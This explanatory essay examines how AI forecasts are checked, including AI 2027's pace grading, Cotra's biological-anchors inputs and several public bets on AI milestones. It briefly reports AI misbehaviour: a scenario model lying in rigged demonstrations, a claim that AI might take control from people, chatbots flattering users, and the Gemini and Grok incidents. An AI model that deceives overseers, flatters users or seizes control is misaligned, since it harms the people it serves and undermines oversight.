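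Todd's other explanation is that he treated equal gains in percentage points as equal steps. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 14% after another two and a half years, while doubling gives an impossible 128%. A more sensible method is to extend the growth in the odds (the ratio of problems solved to problems missed), which gives about 60%.

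Reading scores this way would have improved forecasts that started from low scores, but it can't explain the rise on FrontierMath. The best score went from about 24% to 40.7% during 2025. If the odds had grown at the same rate in 2026, the score would have reached about 60% by the end of the year, or about 67% if the 2025 growth is measured from Epoch AI's lower score for o3, 18.7%. The actual score was 94% by September. Progress on this benchmark really did accelerate, and Todd acknowledges that he gave too little weight to that possibility. Assuming rapid growth can also mislead, as it did with SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

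The timing of Todd's check could exaggerate the pattern, because an underestimate can become clear before the deadline, while an overestimate usually can't be confirmed until the deadline passes. All of the LEAP forecasts in the table above have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high, but he couldn't yet count it as an overestimate.

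Forecasts whose dates have passed don't have this problem. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated all three benchmark scores they had to predict. The AI Digest medians were too low on revenue and on four of five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of those benchmarks. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. So underestimates are still more common among these forecasts, but the AI Digest results are much less lopsided than Todd's conclusion suggests.

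One LEAP forecast that has come due is hard to classify as an overestimate or an underestimate. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel's question about working hours used a baseline of 2%. The economists who produced that baseline later revised it to about 4.1% for November 2024. If Todd's figures come from the same question, panelists expected the share to double from 2%, but it grew by about 40% from 4.1%. They would then have overestimated the growth, and their forecast would have been too low because the baseline was too low.

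Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of his comparison. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Taking 18 months instead of six is a threefold error, even though the one-year delay is smaller than the experts' error on FrontierMath, where AI reached the score expected for 2030 about four years early. The AI Forecast Ledger marks 2025 predictions by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as missed. Leaders also choose what to predict and rarely attach probabilities, while the panel has to answer whatever the institute asks. A fair comparison would need leaders to answer the same questions as everyone else. The leaders' boldest claim, that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, isn't due yet.

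Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Murphy and colleagues noted in November 2025 that effects on total employment were still small, though some studies suggested that AI was reducing entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations. The forecasters deserve only modest credit, because a simple prediction of no change would have been equally accurate. Their GDP forecasts are also compatible with the underestimates of revenue, because an annualised $100 billion is very fast growth for two companies but only about a third of one percent of the American economy.

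## How long-range scenarios and models are graded before their dates arrive

Nobody can yet score the company leaders' forecasts of human-level AI, or the ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Such forecasts can be checked early only if the forecaster also stated what should happen along the way. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without giving intermediate milestones, an omission that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes. Outsiders therefore had to work out for themselves what 2026 should look like if the prediction was on track.

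When a forecast includes more detail, checkers can measure how fast events are progressing relative to its timeline, or compare its numerical inputs with later measurements.

### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress relative to a scenario. Suppose AI reaches some benchmark score in month 10 of a scenario, but real systems reach it in month 15. The multiplier is then 10/15, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means that real progress matches the scenario's pace.

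OpenAI's valuation gives a real example. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading company that is worth $500 billion by June of that year. OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The growth took about six months instead of the scenario's two, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first nine months with events. Both had helped to write it. They put the overall pace at about 65%, based on results like these:

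| Metric | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
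| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. The best score had been 72% at the start, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13.

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged only 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, even though it lowers their own grade, for the sensible reason that they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable AI will become with it.

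The time-horizon result depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The graph that the group shared in 2025 contained an error and didn't show a typical path from its model. The blogger titotal pointed this out along with other mistakes, and the group announced a $500 reward in response. The shared curve is fairer for judging what the group told its readers, but the curve it meant to show is a better test of the model. Switching curves would change the average across six categories by about six percentage points.

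The group's grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up work on AI software, is even harder to interpret because nobody can observe uplift directly. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the writers lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year, so uplift had risen but was barely above the scenario's starting level. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the writers explained that the very low figure of 17% for this metric described the pace of progress, not the level of uplift. The AI Futures Project thinks the revised starting estimate arguably makes the grade too harsh. That is fair if the grade is meant to measure how fast things moved in 2025, but a scenario that starts from too high an estimate is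 still ahead of reality.

### The story, the regrade and the graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the scenario's descriptions were on pace. In the story, companies advertise assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and it also attracted few users. Coding agents quickly became popular, as predicted, but unlike in the scenario, people rarely gave them instructions through workplace chat programs. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine.

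The graders have a lot of discretion in such judgements. *AI 2027* predicted that late 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and users had partly prompted Grok, so Lifland and Kokotajlo left open how far the incident counts against them. They also concede that a long passage about how companies train models was an easy prediction, because it was already true when they published it.

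In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. Progress appears to have sped up, if the figures are taken at face value. If the pace averaged 65% over the nine months to December 2025 and 75% over the sixteen months to July 2026, it must have averaged about 88% over the last seven.

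But the gradings cover different predictions. For the August version, the writers dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly scored well. They also left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company because they lacked data. Part of the change from 65% may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions.

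The story itself did worse in the August grading. Its chapter for early 2026, about coding automation, matched events well, but the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", mostly didn't. As far as the writers know, the Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects or heavily prioritised acquiring computing power. They think the scenario's six-month lag for Chinese models was about right, since one index puts the gap at four months. But they doubt that the leading American companies are as secure against hackers as the fictional one.

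The group's largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, because the survey they used to measure it showed no increase. They now wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but a sceptic could equally question a metric on which the scenario did well. This discretion over which metrics to question is the main weakness of self-grading, although the group publishes a spreadsheet of its February verdicts so that others can redo the calculations.

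Few outsiders have graded the scenario independently. In March 2026 a reader used the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro to produce an estimate of 70% and posted it below the February grading. The figure is close to the writers' own, but the model may have drawn on their published results.

The writers chose a fast scenario, so a multiplier below 1 also doesn't show that they were too optimistic. In *AI 2027*, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, or about 62 months after publication, which implies an average pace of about 0.37 times the scenario's. By that standard, progress so far has been fast, although someone with a late median may expect AI to keep up with the scenario for a while and then stall.

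### Checking the inputs of a model

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the world, and when someone would have that much. Her central date was around 2050. Because the report contains a calculation rather than a scenario, people check it by comparing its inputs with later measurements.

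Cotra based the requirement on comparisons with nature, which she called anchors. One was the computation in a human brain, adjusted for whether AI would need to plan over seconds or years. Another was all the computation in animal brains over evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. OpenAI had used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which rises when companies spend more, when chips become cheaper, and when better algorithms get more out of each operation. If the requirement is 10ᵏ times what is available and effective compute is multiplied by g every year, the wait in years is

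k / log₁₀ g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap at roughly twelve powers of ten. It draws on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 check of a successor model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. Crox compared the model's assumed growth of about 2.5 times a year with a measured rate of about 12. Alexander gives the measured rate as 10.7, combining 3.6 for physical computing power with 3.0 for algorithms.

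Both models assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Alexander finds that their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. But if algorithms contribute a factor of 1.3 to the assumed 2.5-fold annual growth, physical computing power contributes a factor of only about 1.9, compared with the measured 3.6. Part of the difference arose because the models didn't account for training runs getting longer.

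Assuming steady growth from 2020 and a gap of twelve powers of ten, the formula shows how much each error matters:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.5 | 2050 |
| Algorithms corrected | 5.8 | 2036 |
| Physical computing power corrected | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 2032 |

The real models are more complicated, but the simple version gives a date close to Cotra's original one. The largest single error was in the estimate for algorithms, and the smaller errors in physical computing power together mattered nearly as much. Alexander's text obscures this because it gives the expected growth in effective compute as 3.6, which is actually his own figure for the measured growth in physical computing power.

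Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early model, halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Using 68% would have moved the date in the simple calculation only to about 2044. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

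Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn later criticised the model for treating such inputs as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made its results look too certain. The results already varied widely with the choice of settings. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best guess for the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18%, while her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive settings gave 45%.

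### What an input check can't settle

With corrected inputs, Davidson's model forecasts full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of 2040. Alexander attributes the change to new measurements, but in Crox's post those measurements move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a new estimate that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

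Nobody can measure how much computation transformative AI requires until such AI exists. Alexander thinks Cotra's extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the predicted date, though he says this may be luck.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a more specific objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model lowers the computing requirement every year from 2020 onwards as algorithms improve, so its forecast depends on the starting year. Even if algorithms became only 30% more efficient each year, twenty years of progress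 would cut the requirement by a factor of 190.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thinks Cotra's date was too late mainly because her model left out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research. Alexander considers this a minor factor because that speedup has barely begun. Both can be right. The model's assumption of slow growth explains why AI in 2026 is ahead of it, while the missing feedback affects how long the remaining progress will take. When Davidson added the feedback, the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

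Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's date in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubts this, because only one suitable study existed and the other inputs were about right. The commenter replies that Cotra made about five changes in her 2022 revision, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she had more freedom than Alexander thinks. Checking the inputs can't resolve this disagreement, because it shows which numbers were wrong but not why Cotra chose them.

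Cotra doesn't seem to have published a reply to the retrospective. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. She made that revision before ChatGPT came out, and it went in the right direction but left the algorithm estimate largely uncorrected.

### Two forecasts with longer records

Kokotajlo published a scenario before *AI 2027*, called "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He reviewed it year by year in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He foresaw that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine them into agents. He also predicted American limits on chip sales to China, which came in 2022, two years earlier than he expected.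 He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026.

His largest error was predicting that AI propaganda would divide the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024 and companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy. Companies mostly used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

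Collier and Kokotajlo disagree about what the chip error means. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how slowly things happen in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that factories were one case, that he hadn't predicted robots everywhere, and that he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. He concedes that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but thinks the effect might be as large as he predicted and have gone unnoticed. A reader argued that he was right, because chatbots that flatter their users shape opinion less visibly. The propaganda prediction was too vague to count as a clear hit, since it can be defended by saying the effect is hard to see.

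More people have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected computing power and algorithms each to improve about 3.2-fold a year, which together would multiply effective compute by ten. That is close to the measured 10.7, though he wrote four years after Cotra and had better data. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked the figures and found rough support for the predicted pace. A scorecard from mid-2026 rates three of the essay's eight main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

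Aschenbrenner's rough figure of $100 billion a year in AI revenue has held up less well. Jamie Harris, who evaluated the essay in March 2026, found about $60 billion on the most generous accounting, and reports from that spring put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $45 billion. The scorecard's creator judges the forecast behind schedule by either figure.

The scorecard's only "wrong" grade is for the claim that openly available models would fade. The best of them were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary models. A reader objected that the strongest models are still proprietary. The scorecard's creator had graded the broader claim that open models would fade because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it, and promised to reconsider the grade if the gap exceeds 18 months for two generations of models.

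### Whether a good path supports the ending

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the 2021 scenario's success should make people trust *AI 2027*, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years but includes more technological changes, among them AI that learns continuously and AI that takes over AI research. There is also a selection effect, because readers remember the 2021 essay for doing well and rarely go back to scenarios that failed.

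In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from about month 21 to month 33 after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo project new dates by dividing both figures by 0.65, which gives months 32 and 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which in their model moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This method applies one multiplier to two different processes. Progress in 2025 came mostly from people using more computing power and better methods, while in the scenario's takeoff it comes increasingly from AI improving AI. The takeoff could be much shorter than the 18 months the multiplier implies if that feedback is strong, and it may not happen if the feedback is weak.

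When a scenario's early events happen as predicted, that supports its ending only to the extent that people who expect a different ending predicted different early events. Suppose someone gives the takeoff a 30% chance, and thinks a year like 2025 had a 60% chance of happening if a takeoff is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. Seeing that year should raise their estimate of a takeoff from 30% to only 39%.

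Some sceptics expected a similar path. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) expects language models to keep making elementary mistakes through 2027 while the media praise their exam results. *AI 2027* also has unreliable agents in 2025, so real agents' failures that year don't help to decide between the two views. The views clearly conflict about 2027, when Lunt expects AI neither to outperform most AI researchers and coders nor to speed up software projects substantially. In a comment on Lunt's piece, one of the *AI 2027* writers agreed with most of its predictions as a median case, because the scenario had been about that writer's 80th percentile for speed.

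Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, is probably the best early test, because the ending requires AI to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo's simple model in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* starts with AI doubling programmers' speed in August 2026. The gain, which is uplift minus one, then doubles every five months until May 2028, when programmers work 20 times as fast, the level at which he expects AI to have automated coding. Uplift should reach three times in January 2027, five times in June and nine times in November. If good studies at the end of 2027 still find that AI only doubles programmers' speed, the forecast will have failed well before its final date.

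So far, the measurements are too poor for that test. METR's more recent study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of four times in an April 2026 survey, probably an overestimate. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists better uplift studies, METR's time horizon and revenue from coding tools as evidence that could change the group's forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that people would be very confident, even at the end of 2026, about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

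None of these measurements tests the scenario's most serious claim, that AI systems will become able to take control from people. In the chapter on late 2025, a model lies in a few rigged demonstrations. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in real models, but they would probably see it even if people were going to keep control.

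## How public bets on AI milestones work and how they were settled

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and risked only their reputations if a prediction failed. In a bet, a named opponent helps write the terms in advance and collects if the forecaster is wrong. Many prominent forecasters never accept one. Gary Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he made the same offer when Musk predicted superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027. Musk did not reply to either offer.

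### What the stakes imply

Someone who risks $1 to win $4 will lose money on average unless the chance of winning is at least 20%. In general, a bettor who risks r to win w breaks even at a probability of

r / (r + w)

Accepting a bet therefore shows only a lower limit on a person's confidence. Someone who takes the $4 bet may think the chance of winning is 21% or 99%.

The limit also shifts if the money is tied up for years. Suppose the $1 earns no interest for ten years, when it could have grown by 5% a year to $1.63. The bettor gives up $1.63 for a chance at $5, so the break-even probability is 33%. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people expecting AGI soon. They acknowledged in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that long horizons weaken the incentive to bet, and offered a series of two-year contracts as an alternative.

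Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI solved this problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

You can't tell much from the stakes about how likely Yudkowsky thinks the world is to end. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance is 50%. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan to him at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either, so anyone who can borrow for less on similar terms would do better to borrow from the bank, whatever they believe about AI.

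### Scott Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022, Alexander wrote on his blog that image models would soon stop muddling complicated descriptions. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving this might require human-level AI, and they bet $100 at even odds. Alexander argued in *My Bet* that critics kept finding things AI couldn't do, only for the next model to do them. When he gave a later version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's weaknesses, it got between five and seven right.

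Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of his bet on image models. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct "in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

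Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he replaced them with robots, and he counted three prompts as met. One of these called for a farmer in a cathedral. He accepted a robot in a little hat, reasoning that the switch to robots had made farmers harder to draw. The allowance may be fair, but he made it in a bet he stood to win.

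Surge AI, which hires people to evaluate AI, asked ten of them to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. The ten split evenly on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes, according to *Edwin Chen*, a page named after Surge AI's head in an archive of Alexander's blog.

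Later tests show how much the count depended on the judge:

| Model and year of test | Judge | Prompts met |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, 2022 | Alexander | 3 |
| Imagen, 2022 | Surge AI | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | A LessWrong reader | 4 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The reader's score comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, which used only four images per prompt. Alexander judged the fox's lipstick more strictly than the reader did.

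Forecasters also misjudged how strict the judge would be. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win to Chen's satisfaction in 2023, and the community prediction reached 90%. Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) found that DALL-E 3 was one prompt short of winning. In one image that was meant to show an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, so Chen's raters didn't count it as held. The forecasters were right that the technology was close, but a 90% forecast for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.81.

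Gwern accepted the 2025 pictures and judged the basketball to be red after allowing for their overall yellow tint. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered "compositionality", the ability to combine parts as described. Alexander had used the word "master" in the first sentence of his announcement.

The terms were too weak to test mastery. A model that draws a scene correctly only one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten. DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two correct images out of ten. Alexander reports that ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which is much better than the terms required.

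Marcus also suspected that companies had trained their models on the prompts, which had been public for three years. This is possible, but making the prompts public didn't by itself ensure that a model would pass. DALL-E 3 came out more than a year after the bet and still failed three of them.

Marcus also cited new failures that he found within an hour. In four attempts, ChatGPT 4o couldn't draw a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. It also failed on Alexander's own harder prompt, a fox carrying a basketball and reading a newspaper. These examples refute a claim of complete mastery, but they don't show how often the model fails, because Marcus was looking for failures. A better test would use new prompts that were chosen by a rule both sides had accepted, with the prompts kept secret until the day of the test.

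### The olympiad bet and the weight of one result

From a bet at even odds, an observer can infer only that Alexander's probability was above 50% and Vitor's below it. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead stated their probabilities and bet no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

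Yudkowsky and Christiano settled some details before the result. Yudkowsky set aside the IMO Grand Challenge's open-source requirement and said his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist. Christiano later said on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would accept a credible public announcement and either formal or ordinary-language proofs, but no partial credit. After the gold-level results of July 2025, he confirmed that the market should resolve "yes".

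The result favours Yudkowsky by the ratio of the two probabilities:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Suppose an observer had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI progress. The odds move from 1:1 to 2:1, so the observer should now give Yudkowsky's model a 67% chance of being better. An observer who started at 20% should move to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and the first observer would have moved only from 50% to 48%.

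Christiano expressed the stakes in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if it didn't. Yudkowsky's win was therefore modest, and he too had thought gold unlikely. Early trading on Manifold put the chance at 40% or more, and someone who had given it 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by a larger ratio than he beat Christiano. Christiano in turn beat the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by a ratio of 3.5.

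Even a ratio of two may be too large. A commenter objected that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had thought about the olympiad for long, so their numbers were poor summaries of their wider views. The commenter would have shifted the weights by only about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved a sentence about giving Yudkowsky twice his weight into a footnote.

The wider disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world gradually, as Christiano expected, or abruptly. He wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt, or "hard", takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Doubling the odds raises 30% to 46% and 25% to 40%, so his planned changes were close to the one bit he offered Yudkowsky. He also said he would change his mind somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem. The 2025 systems failed problem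 6, which was the hardest that year under his rule.

Christiano didn't think the olympiad bet tested whether progress is continuous in fields with heavy investment, which is closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. They had looked for a better question, and Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double in some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the end. By the time the olympiad market resolved, one reader admitted losing track of which models of the future had led to the disagreement.

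### Caplan grades his own bet

Caplan judges his own bet with Barnett, a researcher then at Epoch AI, instead of leaving it to a neutral panel. According to Caplan, he will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029 and grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. Caplan made the bet after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics exam. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promises.

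Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). He suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, so he gave it a midterm it couldn't have seen. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, another A (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

Those grades are more convincing because Caplan had a stake in giving lower ones. Barnett had also given GPT-4's answers to the first exam an A, but he didn't claim victory in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, because the margin was small. Neither man seems to have published results from a full six-exam test, so the bet has no announced winner. It would be surprising, though, if the models of 2026 couldn't pass.

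A win for Barnett would show that he was right about exams. It would be weaker evidence against Caplan's belief that AI is overhyped, because an AI could get an A in labour economics without having much effect on the labour market. Caplan's separate bet with Holden Karnofsky, who was unsure how AI would turn out but expected dramatic change, addresses the economy more directly. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatic enough effects by the end of 2044. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the test as whether Caplan finds it plausible that those effects occurred. Karnofsky is therefore relying on his opponent's honesty for two decades, whereas an exam leaves a marked paper that others can check.

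### A Turing test in 2029

The oldest of these bets dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The two men published the rules of their bet as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee organises the test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the three people. These requirements make the test much harder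 than the five-minute and 15-minute games that language models have already won.

Kurzweil had an early chance to claim victory in 2014, when news reports announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. He tried the chatbot, found it poor and published the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected many dubious claims before a real success.

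Nobody has yet held the 24-hour test. The bet's registry, Long Bets, is a weak point. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says its website was effectively unusable for several years and recommends closing it. Traders on Manifold expect Long Bets to organise a test in 2029 but doubt that any company will train a model to lie about being human for two hours. Without such a model, Kurzweil could lose even if AI were capable of passing. Kurzweil or his opponent might also concede early, as the hedge fund manager Ted Seides did in 2017, months before his Long Bets wager with Warren Buffett ended.

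*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on Metaculus, had a forecast of 85% in October 2025. The site's median date for an AI passing a long adversarial Turing test is May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. The tests aren't identical and the forecasters may differ, but some of those who forecast 85% may be expecting a concession or a lenient committee.

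### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for AI to perform by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they require eight. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- answer questions about a new novel
- write a biography or obituary without inventions
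- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours

Two of the tasks need expert skill: writing legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

Brundage can miss only two tasks, so for him to win, AI must produce at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel achievements even if it manages everything else. He gave Marcus 10-to-1 odds, risking $20,000 against $2,000. To break even on average, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning and Marcus needs just over 9%. An update to the post warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds, and the warning is sound because a 10% chance of winning would have been enough for him to accept.

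Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner only decides which charities get the money. Losing matters less to Brundage if he likes Marcus's choice of charity. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose control of about $16,000 in donations on average.

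In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". That looks too low, since models now write computer-checkable proofs of major new theorems, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution six days after his count. But neither achievement shows that AI has completed the bet's proof task, which requires it to translate 20 out of 20 papers into computer-checkable proofs. After mathematicians raised concerns, the bettors limited the task to papers that rely mostly on results already in formal libraries. Brundage doesn't seem to have published a count this year, and the bet's panel of judges hasn't ruled.

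The judges can count a task as met if AI could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This prevents Marcus from winning just because no company wants to use AI to write obituaries. But the judges may have to estimate what an untested system could do, and decide whether a screenplay that no studio has produced is good enough for an Oscar.

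## How forecasters revise their dates and how to judge a revision

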